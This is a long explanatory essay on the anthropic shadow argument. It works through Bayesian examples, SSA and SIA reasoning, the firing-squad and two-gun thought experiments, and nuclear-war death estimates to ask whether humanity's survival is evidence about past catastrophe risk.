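Base-rate neglect is the mistake of judging a hypothesis by new evidence alone, ignoring how probable the hypothesis already was. In Thomas's example, 9,990 out of every 10,000 patients with certain symptoms have a disease. A test for the disease misses 1% of ill patients and is always negative for healthy ones. Out of 10,000 patients, about 100 ill ones and all 10 healthy ones will test negative. A negative result is strong evidence of health, but a patient who tests negative still has about a 91% chance of being ill.

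In the volcano example, the single eruption in 11 periods corresponds to the test result. For people who already know that they survived, it is evidence that the higher chance is the true one. But their survival had already made that very improbable, and the eruption isn't strong enough evidence to outweigh it.

The factor of 5.5 comes from assuming that *P* is 1/2 and working out how often survivors would find eruptions. People who estimate a risk from a record have the opposite problem, since they know the frequency and want to find *P*. Someone with strong independent reasons to believe in the higher chance may still believe in it after seeing the record. For example, a person who first thought 1/2 a thousand times as likely as 1/11 would still think it about 14 times as likely after one eruption in 11 periods, because of their prior and not because of the shadow.

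Thomas suggests that misleading comparisons make the shadow seem convincing. One is a fishing net with six-inch holes, which can't catch small fish, so its catch provides no evidence about how many there are. The comparison is persuasive because we assume the size of the holes has nothing to do with the fish. If the net's designer had chosen the holes so that the net would catch every fish in the pond, their size would be evidence that there were no small ones.

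His other comparison is closer to the survivorship bias in Wald's bombers. A researcher who seeks out ten 100-year-olds on a Mediterranean diet will find that none has died of a heart attack. This isn't evidence for the diet, since he would probably have found ten such people even if the diet were unhealthy. If he had chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all had lived to 100, that would be good evidence. The shadow argument treats us like the 100-year-olds. Thomas doesn't claim that we are exactly like the young people, because nobody picked the Earth in advance and then watched it. He uses Jack and Jill to show that we are like someone who saw the Earth survive but could have seen it die.

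### What happens to the other estimates

Thomas applies the same correction to the work of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. Their adjusted calculation assumes that humans became observers at some point, then estimates how much the age of the species adds to this. But humans had to survive to become observers, and that survival is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. We also know that humans became observers no later than today. When Thomas includes all of this, the chance of having become observers by now is a multiplier that is the same for every extinction rate, so it cancels, just as *Q* does for the volcano. The original limits, one in 14,000 and one in 87,000, therefore need no adjustment, even in the model where developing science takes a fixed time.

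Thomas's correction makes the universe look somewhat safer than Tegmark and Bostrom estimated. They used only the date of the Earth's formation, given that observers had evolved. Thomas says they should also have used the fact that no vacuum transition has reached us in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang. Under the same 5% standard, this raises the shortest plausible average wait for a transition from 2.5 billion to 4.5 billion years. Both figures imply a negligible risk in any given year. If Thomas is right, though, Ćirković and colleagues were wrong to dismiss Hut and Rees's argument from the survival of the Earth and the Moon, even if some other part of that argument is weak.

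The disagreement over natural hazards is therefore smaller in practice than in principle. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues already thought the bias was probably minor. Thomas rejects their view that they had to rule out a fixed development time before they could trust the limits.

### Replies to Thomas

Nobody appears to have published a reply to Thomas in 2025 or 2026. The closest work from those years, Burock's *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (2025), argues that the inferences philosophers treat as special to observers apply to any set of things under uncertain selection. Its conclusion resembles Thomas's in spirit, but it concerns anthropic reasoning in general.

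Most of the discussion has taken place online. Rose (2024) shared *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* on the Effective Altruism Forum in a post of the same title, and put the chance of coming to agree with the paper entirely at over 80%. Toby Crisford and Jessica Taylor had argued against the shadow in earlier online posts. Commenters on Rose's post checked the argument with worked examples. In one, a world lasts at most two years, and the risk of extinction at the end of each year is equally likely to be 50% or 10%. An observer in the second year should lower the probability of the 50% risk from one half to 5/14, or about 36%, just as in ordinary updating on an event that harms nobody. The two leading theories of anthropic reasoning, the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions, both give this figure, although their results can differ when there are more years or other inhabited planets.

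The most useful objection came from a commenter named Will Howard, who imagined two people drawing balls from a jar. Jack dies if he draws a red ball. After an unknown number of rounds, he can either draw once more or accept a fixed 10% chance of death. Jill faces the same choice, but her earlier draws were practice and could not have killed her. Howard argued that Jack should ignore his record, because every Jack who reaches the choice has drawn only green balls and so will believe the jar is safe, even if it isn't.

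Howard then simulated the game and withdrew the objection. An invented example shows why he was right. Suppose that half of the jars contain 5% red balls and half contain 25%, and that Jack has survived ten draws. About 60% of players with the safer jar survive ten draws, compared with under 6% of those with the dangerous one. More than nine in ten of the Jacks who reach the choice therefore have the safer jar, and the average risk of another draw is 6.7%. Drawing again is the better policy, though it is a mistake for the minority with the dangerous jar.

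### From volcanoes to weapons

The calculations by Ćirković, Tegmark, Snyder-Beattie and their co-authors mainly concern natural hazards. Tegmark and Bostrom exclude nuclear war and engineered pathogens from their limits, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that the record they use provides no similar guarantee against modern technology. However, the logic of Thomas's reply doesn't depend on the source of the danger, so if it holds for volcanoes, it also holds for wars.

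The objection that replaced every hypothesis's chance of escaping catastrophe with 1 in effect takes survival for granted, so survival can then provide no information. On Thomas's analysis, people should keep the original chances, so survival favours good management over bad by 1.5 to 1, just as it would for a disaster that left witnesses. Survival still can't separate good management from a small hazard, because the anthropic shadow didn't cause that problem.

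The bigger difficulty with technology is that the record is short. Humans have lived with volcanoes for at least 200,000 years but with nuclear weapons for only 81, a period compatible with any constant annual risk up to about 3.6%. This difficulty remains even if the record isn't distorted by the fact that some catastrophes would leave no observers.

The long natural record doesn't fill the gap either, because it covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen, and technology can raise even a natural risk. Air travel can spread a disease that would once have died out locally, and a government might mistake the explosion of a small asteroid for a nuclear attack. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also consider the Cuban missile crisis, using President Kennedy's odds of nuclear war, which were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused human extinction, the lower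 end of his range would imply an extinction risk of about one in 3,000 that year. That is more than four times their most cautious limit for all natural hazards combined.

The natural record does help with particle colliders, because cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years. Most dangerous technologies, such as missile-warning systems and laboratories that modify viruses, have no such natural counterpart.

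In *A Pin and a Balloon* (2022), written before Thomas's paper, Turchin tried to extend the anthropic shadow to human activity in a different way. He accepts that humanity may underestimate natural catastrophes and infers that we are more likely to live in a world where a sterilizing one is long overdue. A surprisingly small human action might then set it off, and Turchin worries that this could happen with runaway global warming. If Thomas is right, the inference fails, because a long quiet history is evidence that no such catastrophe is overdue. But that history shows only how the Earth has responded to natural disturbances, so it gives much less assurance about a disturbance that is faster or larger than any of them. The case for worrying about such a disturbance has to come from climate science rather than from the anthropic shadow.

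## Does the answer depend on how one reasons from one's own existence?

Theories of how to reason from one's own existence differ on whether Jill, Thomas's observer on Mars, may treat fatal eruptions on Earth like coin flips. The two best known are the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA), which sometimes imply opposite answers. If either supported the anthropic shadow, the value of survival as evidence would depend on an unsettled dispute in philosophy.

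### Two worlds

Suppose a fair coin decides how many people a world will contain. Heads produces 10 people and tails produces 1,000. Each person wakes alone in a room with a number on the outside of the door. Someone wakes up knowing all this and wonders how the coin landed.

Under SSA, they reason as if they had been picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in their reference class, the group they count themselves as belonging to. Here that group is everyone in the world. Both worlds contain people, so waking up is no evidence about the coin, and the chance of heads stays at 50%. Then they open the door and read the number 7. A person picked at random would have room 7 one time in ten in the small world and one time in a thousand in the large one. This raises the odds of heads from even to 100 to 1, a probability of about 99%.

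Under SIA, they should treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. The large world, which tails produces, contains 100 times as many people they might be, so before they open the door they should think tails 100 times as likely as heads. Reading the number 7 shifts the odds toward heads by the same factor, which returns the probability of each to 50%.

Both rules have consequences that are hard to accept. SSA, applied to birth order instead of room numbers, leads to the Doomsday Argument, according to which humanity will probably end fairly soon because otherwise we would be surprisingly early in its history. Nick Bostrom objected to SIA by imagining a philosopher who hears of two cosmological theories, one of which predicts a trillion times as many observers. Using SIA, the philosopher concludes that this theory is a trillion times as likely and tells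 the scientists that they don't need to run their experiment.

Neither rule requires that a lottery really took place. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) takes SSA's random draw to mean only that, before you know what your memories contain, you can't tell which of the sets of memories in the universe will be yours. The paper also compares newer principles, including one that adds a sampling step to correct another's tendency to favour crowded universes. No principle is generally accepted, but to answer the question about survival, it is enough to know whether SSA or SIA, applied consistently, ever requires people to disregard the fact that they survived.

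### The Cold War under both rules

Jessica Taylor examined this question for nuclear war. She expected the self-sampling assumption to support the anthropic shadow, at least if only one world has intelligent life, but found that it does not.

In her example, a world has either a high or a low latent risk, which covers things like human tendencies towards conflict and the political systems of the rival powers. The chance of surviving a Cold War is 1% if the latent risk is high and 90% if it is low. The two levels of risk are equally likely, and a Cold War is as likely to happen as not. One billion people live before the time of the Cold War and another billion live after it, unless a Cold War kills everyone. She leaves out the people who live through it to keep the sums simple. An observer finds that a Cold War happened and that they live after it.

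Under SSA, worlds with a high risk and a Cold War start with a quarter of the probability, and 1% of that survives, leaving 0.25%. Worlds with a low risk and a Cold War also start with a quarter, and 90% of that survives, leaving 22.5%. Half of all people live after the war in both kinds of surviving world, so this fraction doesn't change the odds between them. The odds are therefore 90 to 1 in favour of low risk.

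Under SIA, worlds that end in extinction count for half as much because they contain half as many people. This lowers the chance of high risk before any evidence comes in, since high-risk worlds tend to end early. The surviving worlds all contain two billion people, so their relative weights stay the same, and the odds are again 90 to 1.

| What the observer knows | Chance of high risk under SSA | Chance of high risk under SIA |
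|---|---|---|
| Only that they exist | 50% | 43.6% |
| That they live before the time of the Cold War | 58.7% | 50% |
| That they live after a Cold War | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Taylor calculated the first and last rows, and the middle row follows from the same assumptions. The middle row shows that survival changes the view of someone who accepts SSA more than that of someone who accepts SIA. People who live before the war are more pessimistic under SSA, because living early in history is less of a coincidence if history is short. Survival removes this extra pessimism along with the rest.

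Taylor finds that SSA and SIA disagree only when the worlds still possible after all the evidence have different populations. In her example the populations are the same, so both rules give the same odds. Changing the 1% and the 90% would change those odds, but the two rules would still agree.

### Why a third year makes a difference

The two rules also agree in a two-year example that the economist Philip Trammell gave in the discussion of Thomas's paper. Each year has one observer and a 50% or 10% risk of extinction. Under SSA, the chance of being the second-year observer is half the chance that the second year happens, because one is then equally likely to be either of the two observers. That is 25% if the risk is high and 45% if it is low, a ratio of 5 to 9. Under SIA, the low risk starts out more probable because it yields 1.9 observers on average against 1.5, but the final ratio is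 also 5 to 9.

Trammell then let the world last up to three years, and the two rules gave different answers. An observer who knows only that they live in the first year should put the chance of the higher risk at 63% under SSA and 50% under SIA. For an observer in the second year, the figures are 40% and 36%. Survival therefore lowers the estimate more under SSA, by 23 percentage points compared with 14 under SIA. The remaining gap looks like a faint shadow, but it exists only because a third year is still possible and the Doomsday Argument still has some force.

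A real shadow would leave the estimate at 50% in both years. Trammell described a rule that would have this effect. It picks a year at random, then picks a world in which somebody is alive that year, without lowering the probability of the kinds of world that seldom last that long. He doubted that anyone accepts this rule.

Thomas would rather not choose between SSA and SIA. He imagines someone who has lost all knowledge of who they are, and who thinks a world of 10 people and a world of 100 equally likely. When they learn that they are Jacob, the smaller world becomes ten times as likely as the larger, because they had a 1 in 10 chance of being Jacob in the smaller world and a 1 in 100 chance in the larger. So if a coin flip affects how many people will exist, Jacob cannot always match his belief about the coin to its known chance both before and after learning his name. SIA removes the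 conflict because it treats one's existence as evidence for the larger world, which exactly offsets the shift towards the smaller one. Thomas thinks people should match their beliefs to known chances in ordinary life and, in the bizarre case of total ignorance about oneself, "let the chips fall where they may".

Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, pointed out that this amounts to rejecting SSA. He also noted that the comparison between Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars holds even if one accepts SSA, as long as both use the same reference class and it treats them alike. If SSA makes Jack more pessimistic, it makes Jill more pessimistic too, even though no eruption on Earth could have prevented her existence. Any remaining distortion comes from the number of observers in the universe, not from whose life was at stake.

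### Many inhabited worlds

If there is more than one inhabited planet, survival on ours no longer determines the total population, so SSA and SIA can disagree even in the two-year example. In Finnveden's calculation for two planets with the same unknown risk, someone alive in year two should assign the higher risk a probability of 38.5% under SSA and 35.7% under SIA.

The gap grows with the number of planets and depends heavily on the reference class. The table extends his example. It gives the chance that an observer alive in year two is on a planet with the 50% risk rather than the 10% risk.

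| Inhabited planets | SIA | SSA, counting everyone who ever lives | SSA, counting only people in year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| Two, with the same risk | 36% | 39% | 43% |
| Very many, all with the same risk | 36% | 41% | 50% |
| Very many, half with each risk | 36% | 36% | 36% |

Only the 50% in the last column is a complete shadow. If there are very many planets, some will reach year two whatever the risk is. If the reference class contains only people in year two, everyone in it will find that their planet has survived under either hypothesis. Survival is then no evidence for either one, which is the conclusion of the original argument.

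The figures in the middle column depend on how many people live after the danger. Taylor's Cold War example can be set in a universe with very many worlds that share one latent risk and each go through a Cold War. If populations are equal before and after the war, SSA gives odds of 48 to 1 for low risk instead of 90 to 1. If a world that survives goes on to have a thousand times as many people after the war as before it, the odds fall to 1.1 to 1. Coming through the war still changes the odds by a factor of 90, because by the same rule someone living before the war should already have thought high risk 82 times as likely as low, only because of their early date. That pessimism comes from the Doomsday Argument and would be there even if nobody had yet run any risk.

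Toby Crisford had reached much the same conclusion in an earlier post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, after trying to rescue the argument. He could make it work only with a large number of inhabited planets and a reference class limited to observers at the same point in history as us. With a broader class, he got the ordinary estimate from the historical record, combined with the Doomsday Argument. He accepted that the many planets may well exist, but he could see no way to define "the same point in history" for a class that has to include aliens. It might mean 4.5 billion years after a planet forms, 3.7 billion years after life begins on it, or 100,000 years after some species there develops language, and the argument gives no basis for choosing among these.

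Crisford also borrowed a test from Bostrom. In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, the last chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom argues that an application of anthropic reasoning is more scientifically rigorous the less it demands of the reference class. He uses this to explain what is wrong with the Doomsday Argument, which persuades only people who adopt a very broad class. Crisford argues that the shadow fails the same test because it needs a very narrow class. Bostrom also co-wrote the 2010 paper on the shadow. Finnveden searched that paper quickly and found that it never mentions reference classes or SSA, so it can hardly have been defending the unusual version of SSA that its conclusion needs.

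In the bottom row of the table, planets differ in risk, and the update applies in full whichever reference class one uses. Among the people who reach year two, nine live on safer planets for every five on dangerous ones, so anyone who finds themselves alive then should think it more likely that they live on a safer one. Finnveden noted that a large population elsewhere, unaffected by whether our planet survives, has a similar effect if the reference class includes it, because our planet's survival then hardly changes the total number of people in the class.

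Some parts of a risk would be the same in every world, and others would differ. The rate of vacuum transitions would be the same everywhere, as would the physics of nuclear weapons, which limits how hard they are to build and how much they destroy. Political institutions, military habits and the temperament of the species would presumably vary between civilizations. So even on the assumptions most favourable to the anthropic shadow, it would hide only evidence about the shared part of the danger. Survival would still be some evidence that our own civilization is among the better managed ones, which is what people who argue from survival most often want to show.

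### The firing squad

Some defenders of the shadow use neither SSA nor SIA. They say that a person who could not have observed the alternative has nothing to explain. The philosopher John Leslie devised the standard test of this idea. In the usual telling, a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen shoots at a prisoner, and they all miss. The prisoner could say only that if they had hit him, he would not be there to think about it. Leslie thought this was plainly inadequate, and that the prisoner should suspect that the marksmen meant to miss.

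Bayesian updating supports Leslie. Suppose the prisoner first thought there was one chance in a thousand that the squad had secretly agreed to spare him, and that a squad trying to kill him would miss one time in a million. Once he survives the volley, a secret agreement is about a thousand times as likely as the marksmen having tried to kill him and missed.

Leslie was writing about the fine-tuning of the universe: life could apparently exist only if certain physical constants had values within narrow ranges. Some people take this as evidence for a designer, or for many universes with different constants. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, replied that an observation selection effect undermines the inference to a designer, because we could not have observed constants that rule out life. If we treat our existence as background knowledge, we were certain to observe constants that permit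 life whether or not anyone designed the universe, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The shadow argument relies on the same step when it sets the probability of our survival to 1 under every hypothesis.

*Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005) argues that Sober's view would also forbid obviously correct inferences in everyday cases like the prisoner's, and that his mistake is to treat the prisoner's survival as background knowledge. The prisoner learned that he had survived only after the shots, so his survival counts as evidence. A bystander who watched the volley could certainly conclude that the squad meant to miss. If the two talked afterwards, they would have the same facts, so it would be odd if only the bystander could draw that conclusion.

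Philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation* concludes that the objection from observation bias, as Sober and others have put it, fails. *Leslie's Firing Squad Can't Save the Fine-Tuning Argument*, an online essay, defends the opposing view that, from a first-person standpoint, one's own existence needs no explanation. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) treats as unresolved whether the existence of life is evidence or something to assume from the start, and the rest of its argument depends on the answer.

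Part of the disagreement comes from the word "surprised". The prisoner has no reason to be surprised that, whenever he looks, he finds himself alive. He may still be surprised that he is looking at all after such a volley, and only this second surprise bears on the marksmen's intentions. The shadow argument depends on the claim that the living can learn nothing from being alive, which is stronger than the uncontroversial point that the dead make no observations.

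The prisoner was alive before the squad fired, whereas most people alive today were born after the Cuban missile crisis. Someone who was an adult in 1962 was in his position, but someone born in 2000 might never have existed if the crisis had ended in war. If that difference mattered, the two could agree on every event and still have to give different probabilities for how dangerous the crisis had been. Thomas's case of Jack and Jill suggests that they should give the same probability, because the younger person's date of birth is no further evidence about the crisis once both know that the world came through it.

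### Betting on one's own survival

Crisford added another argument to *Against Anthropic Shadow* after a commenter, Jonas Moss, rejected the intuition behind the firing squad. In it, a player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times out of 1,000, and the other fires once in 1,000. The player pulls the trigger, survives, and must play again with either the same gun or the other one.

If survival carries no information, a player who survives the first round should still think each gun equally likely to be the dangerous one, and would switch guns for a trivial reward. But a player who always switches has to survive one shot from each gun, and has about a one in 1,000 chance of doing so. A player who always keeps the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds. Among players who reach the second round, 99.8% of those who keep their gun survive it, compared with 0.2% of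 those who switch.

Anyone who could plan before the first shot would plan to keep the same gun. Players who don't treat their own survival as evidence abandon that plan halfway through, even though it already covered everything that has happened.

Moss had argued for the worm's-eye view, on which people should take their existence as given because they can never find themselves not existing. The bird's-eye view also counts the worlds without them. After Crisford's example, Moss conceded that the worm's-eye player takes existence for granted when learning about the guns but not when acting, since the player still wants to avoid being shot in the next round. This looked incoherent to him, but he was still uncomfortable pretending that anyone could have observed their own non-existence, and thought the right answer might be "something else entirely".

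Crisford admitted that the argument shows only that ignoring survival leads to bad choices, not that it gives the wrong probabilities. A commenter on Thomas's paper, writing as quila, built a position on this distinction, in which people never revise the 50% they began with. When they compare actions, they multiply each hypothesis's original probability by the value of the action and by the chance that they would be alive to take it. With the two guns, this gives a weight of 0.5 × 0.999 to holding the safer gun and 0.5 × 0.001 to holding the dangerous one, so the player keeps the gun. This method always leads to the same choices as ordinary updating. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe would therefore choose the same amount whether it called the result a probability or a weight in a decision.

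Another objection is that surviving teaches a player nothing useful when the best plan is the same in every round. Someone who has decided that the odds are worth taking will keep playing until they die, and surviving another round never gives them a reason to stop. But their confidence in that decision can still grow, and this matters when they face a different choice. Someone forced to play against their own judgement may have good reason to play willingly after a hundred harmless rounds. Most people who lived under the threat of nuclear war did not choose to play.

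A defender of the anthropic shadow can also object that the argument against it needs somebody who could have made a plan before the danger, and that nobody could have done so for hazards that threatened life before humans evolved. Crisford replied by imagining two planets, one of which suffers catastrophes far more often than the other, and people who evolved on a planet with few catastrophes in its past. If they can choose whether to move, discounting their own planet's quiet record could lead them to move to the more dangerous one. In any case, the objection does not apply to technology, because people existed before nuclear weapons and some of them argued about which arrangements would be safest.

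The two guns are an extreme case, and the institutions that handle dangerous technology are unlikely to differ so sharply. Suppose a country can choose between two ways of controlling its weapons. One gets through a generation safely 90% of the time and the other 60% of the time, but nobody knows which is which. The country picks one at random and survives a generation. Its chance of surviving the next generation is 78% if it keeps the same system and 72% if it switches. Survival is therefore a fairly small reason to keep the system, and modest evidence from another source could outweigh it.

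### What a believer in the shadow has to accept

There are two ways to defend the view that survival is no evidence about past risk. Defenders can treat their own existence as certain from the start, but then they must also accept that Leslie's prisoner learns nothing about the marksmen from surviving, and either switch guns for a trivial reward or explain why their choices should ignore their beliefs. Or they can accept SSA and assume that the universe has a great many inhabited worlds, that these all share the same unknown risk, and that people should compare themselves only with observers at the same stage of history. Without the shared risk, survival again counts fully as evidence about past risk. Without the restriction to observers at the same stage, they face the Doomsday Argument, which is a reason for pessimism that doesn't depend on the historical record.

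None of this proves that the shadow is an illusion, because every known theory of anthropic reasoning has some strange results. Finnveden, who rejects SSA, also warned against assuming that any argument in which anthropics plays an important role is valid. A cautious person could give some weight to the possibility that survival is not evidence, and average the estimates with and without updating on it. With 10% weight on the shadow, the chance of high risk in Taylor's example rises from 1.1% to about 6%, a large proportional increase. The doubt matters much less when the evidence is weak. After the country in the previous example survives a generation, ordinary updating lowers the chance that it picked the worse system from 50% to 40%. Giving the shadow 10% weight changes that 40% to 41%.

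## What if the disaster would have left many people alive?

Most of the examples so far involved disasters that would kill everyone. A nuclear war would probably have killed a great many people but not everyone, and the survivors would have known that deterrence had failed. Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* (2013) applies this point to the Cold War. MAD, or mutually assured destruction, is the idea that neither superpower would launch missiles because the other would destroy it in return. Some people say that nobody can tell whether MAD worked, since its failure would have left nobody to notice.

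Kaufman compared the claim to a coin flip in which a demon kills everyone whenever the coin lands tails, so that people only ever see heads. He then supposed that the demon kills everyone after only 40% of tails. If the coin is fair, it lands heads in 500 worlds out of 1,000, and 300 of the other 500 survive tails. Heads therefore came up in 62.5% of the surviving worlds, modestly above the true rate of 50%.

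A war that kills part of the population has a similar effect. Kaufman argued that people today over-sample the peaceful outcome by roughly the ratio of the present population to the population there would be if the war had happened. If a war would have left the world with 4 billion people instead of 8 billion, that ratio is 2. The closer the ratio is to 1, the stronger the evidence from the peaceful record that deterrence worked.

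### The formula

*Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, an essay by an undergraduate philosophy student, puts the same idea into a formula:

*Y* = *AX* / (*AX* + *BX*′)

*X* is the chance that a war happens in a given world, and *X*′ = 1 − *X* is the chance that it doesn't. *A* and *B* are the average populations of the worlds with and without the war. *Y* is the chance that a person picked at random from all these worlds has the war in their past.

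The essay's example is a pair of volcanic islands. One has erupted and has 10 people left, and the other has not erupted and has 20. Half the islands have erupted, but only a third of the islanders live on one that has.

Dividing *Y* by 1 − *Y* gives the odds that an observer has a war in their past. These equal the true odds of war, *X* to *X*′, multiplied by *A*/*B*, the inverse of Kaufman's ratio. Ćirković used the same formula for volcanoes, with the chance that humanity survives an eruption in place of *A*/*B*. So losing half the population has the same effect on the average observer's record as a 50% chance of losing everyone.

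*A* and *B* are populations at the time when people look back, so the ratio between them depends on how fast the population grows after the disaster. If the survivors of a war in 1962 had multiplied as fast as the real population did, the ratio would be the same today as just after the war. Faster growth would have narrowed the gap, and slower growth, which seems likely for some years after the loss of farms, hospitals and trade, would have widened it.

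The essay assumes that a global nuclear war would kill 95% of people and that many versions of our world exist. If half of these worlds have had a war, over 95% of people alive now live in the worlds that haven't. The essay argues from this that historical data "will always show that the policy is effective", however badly deterrence performs. But "always" is too strong, because if 95% of the worlds had fought a war, about 49% of the people alive now would live in those worlds and know that deterrence had failed.

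### How much evidence the filter removes

Suppose the chance of nuclear war over the whole period was either 50% or 1%, and the two possibilities start out equally likely. The table shows how strongly a peaceful record favours the lower figure. The middle columns are based on the assumptions most favourable to the anthropic shadow, which are that very many worlds share the same unknown risk and that people apply SSA only to those alive today.

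| Share of people left by a war | Share of people who see a peaceful record if the risk is 50% | The same if the risk is 1% | Odds for the low risk, many-worlds SSA | Odds for the low risk, other readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 99% | 1.98 to 1 | 1.98 to 1 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 99.5% | 1.49 to 1 | 1.98 to 1 |
| 5% | 95.2% | 99.95% | 1.05 to 1 | 1.98 to 1 |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 | 1.98 to 1 |

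In the second row, a 50% risk means that for every 100 people in peaceful worlds, 50 live in worlds that fought a war, so two thirds of everyone alive sees a peaceful record. At a 1% risk, almost everyone does. Dividing the larger share by the smaller gives 1.49.

The last column applies to SIA, and to SSA if there is only one world. In those cases, the only thing that matters is a world's chance of staying peaceful, which was 99% under one hypothesis and 50% under the other. The number of people a war would have left alive makes no difference.

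The dispute about anthropic reasoning therefore makes a large difference only if a war would have killed nearly everyone. If it would have left half of humanity alive, the chance that the risk was 50% falls from one half to 40% on the reading most favourable to the anthropic shadow, and to 34% on the others. Neither change is large, because avoiding a war that had an even chance of happening isn't very surprising.

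### How many people would a nuclear war leave?

Estimates of deaths from a nuclear war range from hundreds of millions to more than five billion, mostly because they differ on how many people would die of famine. Fires in bombed cities would produce soot. If enough of it rose into the stratosphere, above the weather that would wash it out, it could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests in countries that took no part in the war. Scientists first described this "nuclear winter" in the 1980s.

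In simulations that combine models of climate, crops and fisheries, the largest war involves 4,400 warheads, with targets in the United States, Russia, China, Japan and western Europe. It kills 360 million people directly and puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. Three or four years later, the world's main crops yield about 90% fewer calories. If countries stopped trading food, 5.3 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the simulation would have nothing to eat by the end of the second year.

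The next table shows where these wars fall in the previous one, counting everyone without food as dead and leaving out any later recovery. The first row counts only the direct deaths from the largest war, as if no famine followed.

| War | Deaths, out of 6.7 billion | Share left alive | Odds for the low risk, many-worlds SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,400 warheads, direct deaths only | 0.36 billion | 95% | 1.93 to 1 |
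| India and Pakistan, 100 small warheads, famine | 0.26 billion | 96% | 1.94 to 1 |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger warheads, famine | 2.5 billion | 63% | 1.61 to 1 |
| 4,400 warheads, famine | 5.3 billion | 20% | 1.20 to 1 |

Even in the last row, the peaceful record keeps some value as evidence. In the first two rows, it keeps nearly all of it.

Scientists disagree about which rows are realistic. The US Congress requested the National Academies' review, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The review committee ran no models and gave no death toll. It found uncertainty at every step, including how many weapons the combatants would fire, what would burn, how high the smoke would rise and how markets would react, with the uncertainty accumulating from one step to the next. It thought a country would be more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it. The largest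 war it proposed for future modelling involves 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as in the simulation above. At the launch, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the Academies urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases.

The main scientific dispute is over how much soot from burning cities would reach high altitude. Ross (2025) explains in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that researchers largely agree a great deal of soot at that height would cool the whole planet. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies have mostly predicted severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, have mostly doubted it. Ross thinks the laboratories' interests help explain their doubts, because severe cooling would make even a successful first strike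 disastrous for the attacker. But he accepts that some of their criticisms are fair, and where scientists work doesn't show whether they are right. A United Nations panel is due to report on the question in 2027.

However, the argument from survival concerns wars that could have happened in the past, not a war today. The National Academies criticised earlier studies for assuming exchanges of tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, which no longer match the world's stockpiles. Those scenarios are closer to what the superpowers held in the 1980s. A war then might have left fewer people alive than one now, which would put it lower in the table.

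### The missing middle

In *Anthropics doesn't explain why the Cold War stayed Cold*, a blogger asks why the first two world wars happened if a selection effect explains the absence of a third. The Second World War killed about 2% of humanity, so worlds that fought it have nearly as many people as worlds that didn't. By the formula, the selection effect therefore makes us only slightly less likely to find ourselves in a world that fought it. The same would be true of a limited nuclear war.

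This is the basis of an argument made in the discussion of Buck's (2020) post *How good is humanity at coordination?* The post describes two reactions to the history of nuclear weapons. One camp, which Buck leans towards, sees a long list of near misses and concludes that people can't be trusted with extremely dangerous technology. The other sees that nobody has used a nuclear weapon or set one off by accident since 1945, and concludes that people handle such technology well.

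Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who broadly shares the second view, pointed out that no man-made risk had killed even 10% of humanity. He thought that a nuclear or biological catastrophe of about that size had been far more likely than one that killed 90% or more. If people were as reckless as the first camp believes, the record should contain some middle-sized disasters, since enough people would have survived to know about them. Likewise, a limited nuclear war in our past would be more likely if many nuclear crises had come close to war than if they had been safe. Buck partly agreed. He accepted that his view had predicted a world in which somebody fired nuclear weapons without killing everyone, and that this counted against it.

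Another commenter, Rafael Harth, replied that people are more likely to find themselves in undamaged worlds because those worlds have more people. He suspected that nuclear weapons had been used in most branches of the multiverse, but that those branches contain far fewer observers. He conceded that the peaceful record is still some evidence of competence, though much weaker than it looks.

How much this reply explains depends on how deadly the wars would have been. As an illustration, *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* treats four close calls as coin flips between peace and global catastrophe, which makes the chance of peace after all four 6.25%. If a war leaves 5% of people alive, as the essay assumes, 43% of people alive now across all worlds would have a war in their past, so a peaceful record like ours would be nothing unusual. If a war leaves 20% alive, as in the worst famine simulation, the figure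 rises to 75%. If it leaves 90%, the figure is 93%, and only about one person in fourteen would see a peaceful record. So if the crises were coin flips, the larger populations of undamaged worlds can explain why we see no war only if almost any war would have killed nearly everyone.

*A* is an average over the kinds of war that might have happened, so we don't need to know which kind it would have been. Occasional limited wars raise *A* considerably. In the choice between a 50% and a 1% risk, if a war would leave 5% of people alive, the peaceful record favours the low risk by only 1.05 to 1. If one war in ten would have been limited and left 90% alive, the odds become 1.13 to 1. If half the wars would have been limited in this way, the odds are 1.47 to 1, close to the figure for a war that always kills half of humanity.

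In a similar case in the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden compared two equally likely hypotheses about human competence. If people are competent, there is a 70% chance that everyone survives, a 20% chance that only 5% of people do and a 10% chance that nobody does. If they are less competent, the 70% and 10% chances are swapped. Everyone has survived. Under SSA, with many worlds and a reference class of people alive in the current year, this raises the probability of competence only from 50% to 52%. Under SIA, it rises to 87.5%.

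If he had assumed that the middle outcome left 90% of people alive instead of 5%, the SSA figure would be 69%. The SIA figure would still be 87.5%, because it depends only on the 70% and the 10%.

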